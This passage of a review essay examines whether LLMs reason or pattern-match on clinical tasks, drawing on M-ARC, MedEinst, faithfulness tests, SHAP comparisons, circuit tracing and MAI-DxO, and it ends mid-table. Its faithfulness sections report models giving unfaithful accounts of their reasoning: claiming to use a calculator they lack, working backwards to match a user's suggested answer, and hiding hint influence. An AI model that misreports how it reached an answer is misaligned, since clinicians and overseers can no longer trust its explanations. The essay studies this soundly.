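The *Einstellung* effect, which Abraham Luchins described in people in 1942, is the tendency to keep applying a familiar method when it no longer fits. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to trigger this effect in LLMs. The questions need only basic medical knowledge, and 53 of them include an option to seek more information.

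In one question, a patient who takes a blood thinner is lethargic and has an abnormal brain-wave recording. Those cues usually suggest bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o's answer was still a suspected brain bleed. Another question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. o1's answer was to repeat the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist.

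Five physicians took the test online within two hours, or 72 seconds per question, and averaged 66%. The best models available at the time scored about 50%. Newer models have reached the physicians' average. The table combines the original results with those of Merenda and colleagues, who reran the same questions in a slightly different format.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 23% | Merenda and colleagues |
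| GPT-4o | 34% | Merenda and colleagues |
| o1 | 48% | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, first version | 52% | Kim and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | Merenda and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 56% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Five physicians | 66% | Kim and colleagues |
| o3 | 68% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | Merenda and colleagues |

The physicians' average comes from only five people and could be off by about 15 points in either direction, so Gemini's lead does not prove that it beats physicians in general. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), the M-ARC team's follow-up, found that strong reasoning models now perform at the human level on these questions and avoid the traps more often than weaker models. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the top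 five models got 55% to 70% right.

Those questions show whether people and models make the same mistakes. On 20 of the 100 questions in the original study, most physicians gave the wrong answer. Physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the same 20, close to its 52% overall, so the questions that were hard for physicians were not noticeably harder for the model. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. Of the 20 questions, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight.

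A much larger test seems to contradict this progress. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case, in which an LLM replaced the findings that point to the original disease with findings that point to a rival and left the rest of the description almost unchanged. The last three columns show how each model answered the trap case when it had diagnosed the control correctly.

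| Model | Control case right | Switched to the new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

Three strong models from 2025 appeared to ignore the decisive evidence about half the time. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid, so poorly written cases cannot explain most of the failures. But the physicians did not have to diagnose the cases themselves, and the way the team chose the cases exaggerates the effect.

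Chen and colleagues started from cases in which the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest rival differed by less than half a percentage point. A control accuracy of about 50% is therefore roughly what choosing between the two at random would give. A model that slightly favours pneumonia over bronchitis whenever the evidence is close will get the control right when the answer is pneumonia, and only then will its response to the trap count. The measure thus selects cases in which the model already favoured the old diagnosis. The new findings should still have changed its answer, and often they did not, but a fairer measure would also include the pairs in which the model initially favoured the other diagnosis.

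To check each trap, the team asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 whether the case pointed to the new diagnosis, and kept the trap only if at least two agreed. The models could often recognise the right diagnosis when the question named it, but then failed to produce it unprompted. This resembles the gap between items and probes in the study by Jullien and colleagues. Doctors, too, may recognise a disease they had not considered once a colleague suggests it.

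### What a fall in accuracy proves

A fall in accuracy shows that the surface of a question affected the answers, but other things may have affected them too. When DeepSeek-R1 drops from 63 correct answers to 57, the six lost answers suggest that it relied on familiar options, but recalling the removed option cannot explain the 57 it still got right. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than the fact that accuracy fell, and it varies so much between models that a single verdict on LLMs would be wrong for some of them.

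People's everyday judgements also depend on irrelevant content, and physicians missed a third of the M-ARC questions under time pressure. If a fall in accuracy proved that a model cannot reason, it would prove the same of the physicians. Defenders of the pattern-matching view can reply that a physician who has the missing brain pointed out will understand the mistake at once and avoid it in the next question. That is plausible, but M-ARC did not test it in physicians or models. The physicians and DeepSeek-R1 also had trouble with different questions, so the fact that both made errors does not show that they did so for the same reasons.

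Favouring familiar answers can also be rational, because most patients have common diseases and an odd detail in a medical record is often a typing error. A careful Bayesian would therefore need strong evidence to abandon the usual answer. This at least partly justifies choosing the familiar answer in MedEinst's near-ties, but not in cases where the evidence rules that answer out. A patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, and a disease that DiagRare's rules have eliminated cannot be the diagnosis, however strongly it was expected.

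A better experiment would vary the strength of the contrary evidence instead of adding it all at once. A model that weighs evidence should abandon the familiar answer once the contrary evidence is strong enough, and should need less of it when that answer was less probable to begin with. If the model is matching surface features, it would switch when the wording becomes unusual enough, regardless of how strong the evidence is. Giving the same series of questions to physicians, with and without time pressure, would show how much of the remaining tendency to keep the familiar answer is specific to LLMs.

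### Proofs that software can check

The strongest evidence on the other side, that language models do reason, comes from mathematics. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026 by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly.

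One such sphere refutes the conjecture, but proving that a sphere is exotic means ruling out every possible smooth match. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks each step against the axioms, the definitions and the results already proved. A human reader might accept an invalid step because it looks plausible, but Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid.

This shows that an AI model can produce a long chain of valid deductions to a conclusion that nobody had proved before. The model could not have recalled the proof, because none existed. It surely used techniques from its training text, as mathematicians use techniques they have learned, but it had to combine them in a way that satisfied every condition at once. In early 2025, reasoning models were still making errors in the Tower of Hanoi after about 40 moves. Anyone who argues that such failures reveal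 a permanent limit on deduction by AI now has to account for this proof.

The proof is weaker evidence about an ordinary clinical answer, partly because Lean checks the finished proof, not how the model found it. A system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that passes. A medical chatbot usually gives one answer after seconds or minutes, and no program can verify that answer as a whole. Software can check isolated rules, such as the minimum kidney function for taking metformin, but not whether a tired patient's vague symptoms justify an urgent referral.

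Mathematics also begins with premises that everyone accepts. In a clinic, much of the work is deciding what the premises are, such as whether a blood pressure reading is reliable, whether the physician's note is right, or which of twenty details matters. The conclusion often follows in a step or two. "No brain, so no brain bleed" is a far shorter deduction than any in the six papers, and GPT-4o failed at it because it did not give enough weight to the decisive fact. The ability to carry out a long proof helps only if the model first identifies that there is a deduction to make.

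## Do the reasons a model gives match how it reached its answer?

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's method from its answers. Reading the model's explanation would be easier, but even a sound explanation of a correct answer may not describe how the model reached it. Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of a heart attack as high and cites chest pain, age and smoking. It may have weighed all three, or it may have relied on chest pain alone and mentioned age and smoking because medical texts usually do. A doctor would approve of the explanation in either case, because it would be the same.

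*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince a reader, and faithful ones, which describe what led to the answer. An LLM's training text contains many plausible explanations to imitate, but no record of the model's own computation.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer only if it comes before the answer, because it is then part of the model's input when the model computes the answer. Even then, the answer need not depend on it.

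Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer by comparing the rule it states with its predictions, by changing the input or its written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by examining activity inside the network.

### Stated rules and actual predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 became less accurate as tables gained columns. They also asked it to label new points in their 20 artificial two-column tasks and state the rule it had used. They then drew the class boundary that each stated rule implied and judged by eye whether the rule and the predictions fitted the true pattern.

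The predictions and the rule both fitted the data in six of the 20 tasks. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not, and in the other ten, neither fitted. The rule was therefore wrong in 14 tasks, although it usually sounded reasonable.

The four tasks with good predictions and a bad rule are the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model that followed the bad rule would have given wrong labels. The ten failures are harder to interpret because Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the rule and the predictions with the data, not with each other. A model that faithfully followed a bad rule would therefore also count as a failure.

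Even the six successes don't show that the model used its stated rule. On these tasks, its predictions closely resembled those of methods that label a point by its neighbours, and with enough examples such a method produces almost the same map as the correct rule. The model may have labelled the points by their neighbours and described the overall pattern afterwards. An experimenter could test this by putting one wrongly labelled point in the middle of a class. A model applying a rule such as "everything inside the circle is class 1" would still label the surrounding points correctly, while a model relying on neighbours would mislabel them.

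### Deleting steps and planting hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested whether the reasoning steps models wrote out affected their answers to 100 MedQA exam questions. The researchers blanked out one step at a time, reran the model, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes this kind of test by Afolabi and colleagues. It reports that only about 10% of steps were causal, and that deleting a step improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The review considers this consistent with models making up reasons for answers they had already reached.

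The other 90% of steps may still have been useful. A step often repeats a fact from the question, so the model still has that fact when the step is deleted. Two steps may also each be enough to support the answer, so deleting either one changes nothing. Comparing how often deletions improve answers with how often they harm them is more informative, because deleting useful steps should mostly do harm. But if a model's answers vary from run to run, some will improve and others will get worse by chance.

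In other tests, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's working mentions the hint when its answer follows it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises later results, which are more mixed. Three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without a reasoning mode. However, in a test on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So if a model's working doesn't mention a hint, that is weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

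*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's working can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. For example, a doctor may notice a rash only because of a colleague's remark, but still base the diagnosis on the rash. The objection is sound in principle, but it makes faithfulness harder to measure, because researchers then have to show that the stated reasons affected the answer. By the usual hint test, at least 65% of the working from the larger models in the study was still unfaithful.

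### Which facts moved the prediction

When a model makes a prediction from a patient's data, its explanation is faithful if the facts it cites are the ones that influenced the prediction. Feature attribution estimates how much each fact influenced it. The most common method, SHAP, is based on a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for an average patient. For this patient, it predicts 20% given only their age, 14% given only that they smoke, and 30% given both. Adding age first raises the prediction by 10 percentage points, and adding it second raises it by 16. SHAP averages the two, so age contributes 13 points. Smoking adds either 4 or 10 points, so it contributes 7. The two contributions add up to 20 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average. With more facts, SHAP averages over all the orders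 in which they could be added, or over a sample of them.

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, compared an LLM's stated reasons with the SHAP values of an XGBoost model. They trained the XGBoost model on 8,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They then gave 300 other cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, and asked it, for each one, to answer yes or no, state its confidence, and rank the five facts that mattered most.

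The researchers tried four prompts. One contained only the patient's data. The others added four labelled examples, the five most important facts according to XGBoost's SHAP values, or both. In the table, overlap is the number of facts that appear in both models' top-five lists, divided by the number that appear in either list.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overlap with XGBoost's top five |
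|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 86% | 0.15 |
| With SHAP values | 52.0% | 86% | 0.66 |
| With four examples | 68.3% | 94% | 0.20 |
| With both | 75.3% | 94% | 0.74 |

XGBoost was right in 82.3% of the same cases. With only the patient's data, Qwen identified none of the patients with kidney injury, so it probably answered "no" every time. Its average confidence was 86%. Adding examples to the prompt raised its confidence in both right and wrong answers, and that confidence barely distinguished between them (AUROC 0.533).

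Qwen's confidence also did not depend on how hard the case was. For the 105 patients about whom XGBoost was most certain, XGBoost was right 99% of the time, while Qwen with examples was right 65% of the time and its stated confidence was 94%. For the 35 patients about whom XGBoost was least certain, Qwen was right 54% of the time and its stated confidence was 93%. A separate program that compared the two models' answers and reasons predicted when Qwen was right better than Qwen's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.71.

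These results show that this model's stated confidence was useless, but they do not apply to every LLM. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, GPT-5's probabilities for clinical events were close to the observed frequencies.

The table also shows that Qwen's reasons and answers could change separately. Adding SHAP values made its list of reasons much more like XGBoost's but raised its accuracy by only three points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption", because the model repeated the reasons without adjusting its conclusions to match. Adding examples raised accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the reasons. If the listed reasons had determined the answers, a large change in one should usually have come with a large change in the other.

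The combined result of 75.3% calls for more caution. The SHAP values showed whether each of the five facts raised or lowered this patient's risk according to XGBoost, and that is often enough to infer XGBoost's prediction. Qwen may have learned from the examples only how to use that information.

### Whose reasons are the standard?

Low overlap with XGBoost does not by itself show that an LLM's explanation is unfaithful, because two models can use different facts and each describe its own method correctly. The same problem affects *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of deaths in intensive care. A small Llama model received a patient's data and XGBoost's predicted risk, and had to explain that prediction without seeing its SHAP values, so its explanation could only be a guess at which facts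 XGBoost had used.

When the language model explained the prediction in one step, its overlap with XGBoost's three most important facts averaged 0.171, or less than one shared fact per patient. The researchers also divided the task into four steps, including one that checked clinical guidelines. The explanations then used guidelines far more and seemed slightly more plausible, but overlap fell to 0.077. With only 14 patients, the difference in overlap may be due to chance, but the comparison illustrates how an explanation can become more convincing without describing more accurately how the model made its prediction.

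AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, 2025) made a more direct comparison by calculating SHAP values for the LLMs themselves. To do this, they asked three small models for the probability that a borrower would repay a loan, and repeatedly replaced some of the 21 facts about the borrower with typical values to see how the answer changed. This took about 440 runs per loan, so they used a sample of 250 loans. They also asked each model whether each fact would help, harm or not affect an application.

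The stated directions often matched the SHAP values. For the lender's own credit grade, they matched in all three models. In all three models' explanations, a high debt-to-income ratio also made repayment less likely, which fits common sense about lending, but in Gemma 2 9B high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

The question was about a type of fact, not a particular loan, so a model could answer it from general knowledge of lending. A match is therefore weak evidence that the model can report its own method. The mismatch is stronger evidence that it cannot, although SHAP values from so few runs are approximate, and SHAP can create unrealistic borrowers, such as one with an excellent credit grade and a very high interest rate.

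The study also shows why a fitted model is a poor standard for judging whether an LLM's stated reasons are faithful. Higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, the trained baseline, but lowered it in all three LLMs. LightGBM ranked borrowers better overall, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.67 for the best LLM. Even so, an LLM that gave a high interest rate as a warning sign would have described its own predictions correctly.

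### Working that makes answers worse

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared how well models performed when prompted for only an answer and when prompted to reason step by step first. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing a disease from a patient's notes and extracting details about drugs. The score averages several measures, including accuracy and word overlap with a reference answer.

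Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3 points, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. Weaker models generally lost more, and the worst-affected model lost about a quarter of its score. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. These results extend Shin and Kim's finding that written reasoning lowered accuracy on hospital records to a much wider range of tasks.

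Many of the tasks involve finding information in a text, which takes little reasoning, so the study doesn't show that reasoning harms clinical inference in general. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it, so for them the comparison shows only the effect of asking for more reasoning.

The study did not test faithfulness, but its results count against the idea that written working never affects the answer. If that were true, asking for working should not have lowered so many scores. The change in prompt and answer format may explain part of the drop, but the drop also grew with the length of the working, from about 5% for GPT-4o's shortest tenth of workings to about 15% for its longest tenth. Longer workings tend to accompany harder questions, but Wu and colleagues compared each group with direct answers to the same questions, and scores for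 the direct answers fell much less.

The drop was smaller when the model's written reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's notes. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) appeared more often in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check four models' written reasoning for errors on three difficult tasks, which involved predicting death or diagnosing a disease. The table gives the share of answers whose reasoning contained each type of error.

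| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Important facts left out | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Too incomplete to justify the answer | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

Me-LLaMA is a medical model, but its developers trained it mainly to answer medical questions, not to interpret patient records. A clinician reviewed a sample of 200 workings and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had identified. That figure does not show how many errors o3 missed. One recurring mistake was treating a patient's past illness as current.

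### Two scores from the same jury

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's reasons and answers are closely connected. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the records and scans of 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. A jury of three LLMs then scored each model's diagnosis and clinical reasoning from 1 to 5.

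The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and always differed by less than three points. Bassett and colleagues say that fully answering whether models reason is beyond the study's scope, but they conclude that the correlation "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The correlation shows that the explanation fits the diagnosis, but it cannot show that the explanation produced the diagnosis, because pattern matching would lead to the same correlation. A model might recognise jaundice and a positive hepatitis B test as a familiar combination, give the diagnosis, and then write the standard textbook explanation. Both scores would be high. If it matched the case to the wrong disease, it would write the textbook explanation for that disease, and both scores would be low.

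The scoring probably also strengthened the correlation. The same jury gave both scores and did not see the patients' data, so it could not check whether the findings in an explanation were real. The paper defines the reasoning score as agreement with the specialists' reasoning, but also says that the jury did not receive that reasoning. If so, the jury could judge an explanation by little more than its general quality and the correct diagnosis.

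The jury's scores correlated with the specialists' scores at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. Both correlations are lower than the one between the jury's own diagnosis and reasoning scores. Some of this difference is because specialists' judgements vary, but we would also expect it if the jury's opinion of the diagnosis influenced its opinion of the reasoning.

The correlation does rule out the possibility that the models wrote the same vague reasoning whatever the diagnosis. To learn more, the researchers could hide the diagnosis from the people scoring the reasoning, or change a decisive test result and check whether both the diagnosis and the reasons change.

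The researchers accidentally ran something like the second test when they first gave the models images of the radiology reports at a resolution too low to read. When they repeated the test with readable reports, scores rose for six of the seven models they compared, by 0.09 to 0.37 points on the five-point scale. These six models' outputs therefore depended on the reports' content. This is better evidence than the correlation that the models used the patient's information, but it does not show how they combined the reports with the other evidence.

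### A diagnosis the prompt does not name

Researchers can examine a model's network to see whether it uses an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024.

An artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in network that imitates parts of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model processed a prompt. Because the stand-in is imperfect, these traces were only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by suppressing the same features in the original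 model and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and its answer was visual disturbances. These are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

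The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it became active inside the network. Pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation for the pain, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

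This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because removing the intermediate diagnosis changed the answer in a way that makes medical sense. The model combined several findings into an unstated diagnosis and used it to choose a question. But each link, from pregnancy and high blood pressure to preeclampsia and from preeclampsia to visual disturbances, might still be a learned association. The experiment also does not show whether the model gave each finding its proper weight, and the researchers chose a textbook case.

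In a less typical case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain would raise suspicion of a life-threatening heart problem. Features for such a problem were active, but the symptoms in the prompt contributed only weakly to activating them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

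A simpler example shows that a model can use both inference and a memorised association to answer the same prompt. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so this intermediate step affected the answer. The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped the step.

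### Adding one way and explaining another

The same study includes a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. When adding 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in its computation. According to them, the model learned to add and learned to describe addition through different processes. Training rewarded correct sums, whatever method produced them, and explanations that resembled those people write.

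A model can explain its method unfaithfully even when that method works in many contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and the year of a journal article. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, a sum that involves adding the final digits 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had memorised a small fact but applied it to very different subjects, which is partly what distinguishes a rule from a remembered answer.

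The working a model writes before its answer may match how it reached the answer on one problem but not on another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, evidence from inside the model showed that it calculated the root of 64, as its working stated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator it did not have, and the researchers found no evidence of a real calculation.

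In a third version, the user suggested an answer to a problem that involved this cosine. The model worked backwards, choosing a value for the cosine that would give the user's answer. With a suggested answer of 4 and a final step that multiplied by 5, it gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the working changed to match. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the answer. A reader could not have told from the written steps alone which version showed how the model reached its answer, but changing the suggestion revealed this without looking inside the network.

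Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even the successful examples they present capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also does not explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt over another, so it cannot show why the model used the user's suggestion at all.

More recent work supports the idea that models can use intermediate conclusions, but only in narrow settings. The evidence from Tsvilodub and colleagues, for example, comes from a small model specially trained to recommend flights. Neither study traced how a current reasoning model combines a long list of findings into a patient's risk. For that task, the best available check is still to change one finding at a time and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

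## What the evidence means for clinical decisions

A hospital choosing an LLM might reasonably ignore the dispute over logic and pattern matching. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium steadies mood. They use both drugs because patients get better. By that standard, a hospital would use an LLM that improves patients' outcomes and reject one that harms patients, whether or not the model reasons logically.

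Knowing the mechanism behind an outcome helps to predict what will happen to patients outside the test. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug will avoid it in kidney failure, even if the trial enrolled nobody with that condition. If an LLM relies on resemblance between cases, we should expect it to fail on patients who look ordinary except for one decisive fact. Outcome data will rarely reveal these failures. Suppose a model always fails on a type of patient who makes up one in 1,000. Those failures lower its overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a test needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient.

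The comparison with lithium is also too favorable to LLMs. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but an LLM's answers depend on the prompt. GPT-4, for example, ranked heart attack patients less accurately when it received the same facts in stages. An LLM's developer may also replace the model at any time. Doctors trust lithium because it helped patients in trials, while most of the evidence on LLMs comes from exam questions, old records and simulations.

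A hospital therefore has less need to know how a model works when the tests cover its patients well. If it has outcomes for thousands of similar people, that knowledge adds little. Tests cover unusual patients less well, and nobody can yet trace how a current model weighs a long list of findings. For these patients, the hospital mostly has to rely on test cases written to provoke the failures that pattern matching would cause.

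### Treating everyone above 20%

Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a score that ranks patients well can still lead to unnecessary treatment if it overestimates their risk. In UK Biobank, GPT-4 ranked people almost as well as two established scores but greatly overestimated their risk. Han and colleagues reported how each method performed at a ten-year risk threshold of 20%. The table applies their figures to 1,000 people, of whom 66 will have a heart attack or stroke.

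| Method | Flagged, has an event | Flagged, has no event | Not flagged, has an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 398 | 16 |
| Framingham score | 33 | 196 | 33 |
| ACC/AHA score | 14 | 61 | 52 |

GPT-4 finds 36 more of the people who will have an event than the ACC/AHA score does, but it also flags 337 more people who won't. Whether that is better depends on how bad missed cases are compared with needless treatment.

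Let B be the average benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. Treating a patient with risk p is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > H / B

A doctor who chooses a threshold of 20% implicitly values B at four times H, because p / (1 − p) is 0.25. On that valuation, acting on GPT-4's flags does 50 × 4 = 200 units of good and 398 of harm, which is much worse than treating nobody. The ACC/AHA score roughly breaks even, with 56 units of good and 61 of harm.

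If the treatment is a cheap pill with few side effects, B might be 20 times H. GPT-4's flags then produce 1,000 units of benefit and 398 of harm, a net gain of 602, compared with 280 of benefit and 61 of harm for the alternative, a net gain of 219. The two net gains are equal when B is a little over nine times H, and below that ratio the alternative is better.

For cheap pills, a doctor who values B at 20 times H should use a threshold of about 5%. At that threshold, the ACC/AHA score would also flag many more people and find many more of the events. It ranks people at least as well as GPT-4 does, so it should do about as well, and GPT-4 is not the better tool. GPT-4's apparent advantage arises because its threshold is labelled 20% but is much lower in practice. With a calibrated score, the doctor chooses the low threshold deliberately.

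The size of the error also varies between populations. GPT-4 overestimated risk even more in the Korean cohort than in the British one, so a doctor who lowered its estimates by the amount that suited British patients would still overtreat Korean patients.

### Finding the evidence as well as weighing it

Risk scores start from a fixed list of facts, but a doctor making a diagnosis also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do this, using the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with one of four causes of acute abdominal pain. The database's terms ruled out GPT-4, so the study used Llama 2 and models derived from it.

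The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors when given all the facts about 80 of the patients. On the full dataset, their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when they had to request the information themselves. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory values as low, even with the normal range printed beside each result. Hager and colleagues concluded that LLMs were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. That was a fair conclusion about those models, but they are now several generations old and their scores are out of date.

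Microsoft has since run a similar test with much stronger models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what is requested. If the journal didn't report a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wasn't useful. Another LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

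Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), has one LLM play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's output for mistakes. In the 2025 version, using this panel with OpenAI's o3 mainly curbed test ordering. The average bill for visits and tests fell from $7,850 to $2,397, while accuracy barely changed, from 78.6% to 79.9%.

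The journal *Science* published the current results in October 2026. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of American emergency department cases, which were more typical of ordinary practice, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

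Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 2025 version denied doctors the textbooks and colleagues they normally rely on. The two figures for physicians partly address this objection. Books and searches evidently help, but they close less than a quarter of the gap. Colleagues might close more of it. The physicians were also generalists, and in a real hospital patients this puzzling would go to specialists or a team.

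Memory could also explain the results, because the journal's cases are public. But Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases out of the system's development, and many of those appeared after the models' training data ended, so recall is a poor explanation for the results on them. A more serious limitation is that every journal case has a diagnosis to find, so the results provide little evidence of how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. They also don't establish how the system reasons. The instructions call for Bayesian updating, but accuracy and cost measure only the outcome, and the panel's probabilities along the way could be incoherent.

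EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study in the emergency department and wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should begin to provide evidence on those outcomes.

Researchers from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already compared doctors with o1, a model from 2024, partly on 76 real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model did better across a range of diagnostic tasks, but still advises doctors to treat such models as an aid until prospective studies have been done. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates the possible benefit with a patient who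 had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after treatment. The medical team suspected that the drug had stopped working, but the model correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

By contrast, models in a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible, according to M3 Global Research. Both findings can be true, since a model may do better than the average doctor and still settle on a diagnosis too soon.

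### From knowing a guideline to using it

Most patients need a guideline applied correctly more than they need a brilliant diagnosis. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten current systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. Doctors divided the ideal response to each item into points and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. A response with a serious safety error scored zero on that item.

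| Type of item | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
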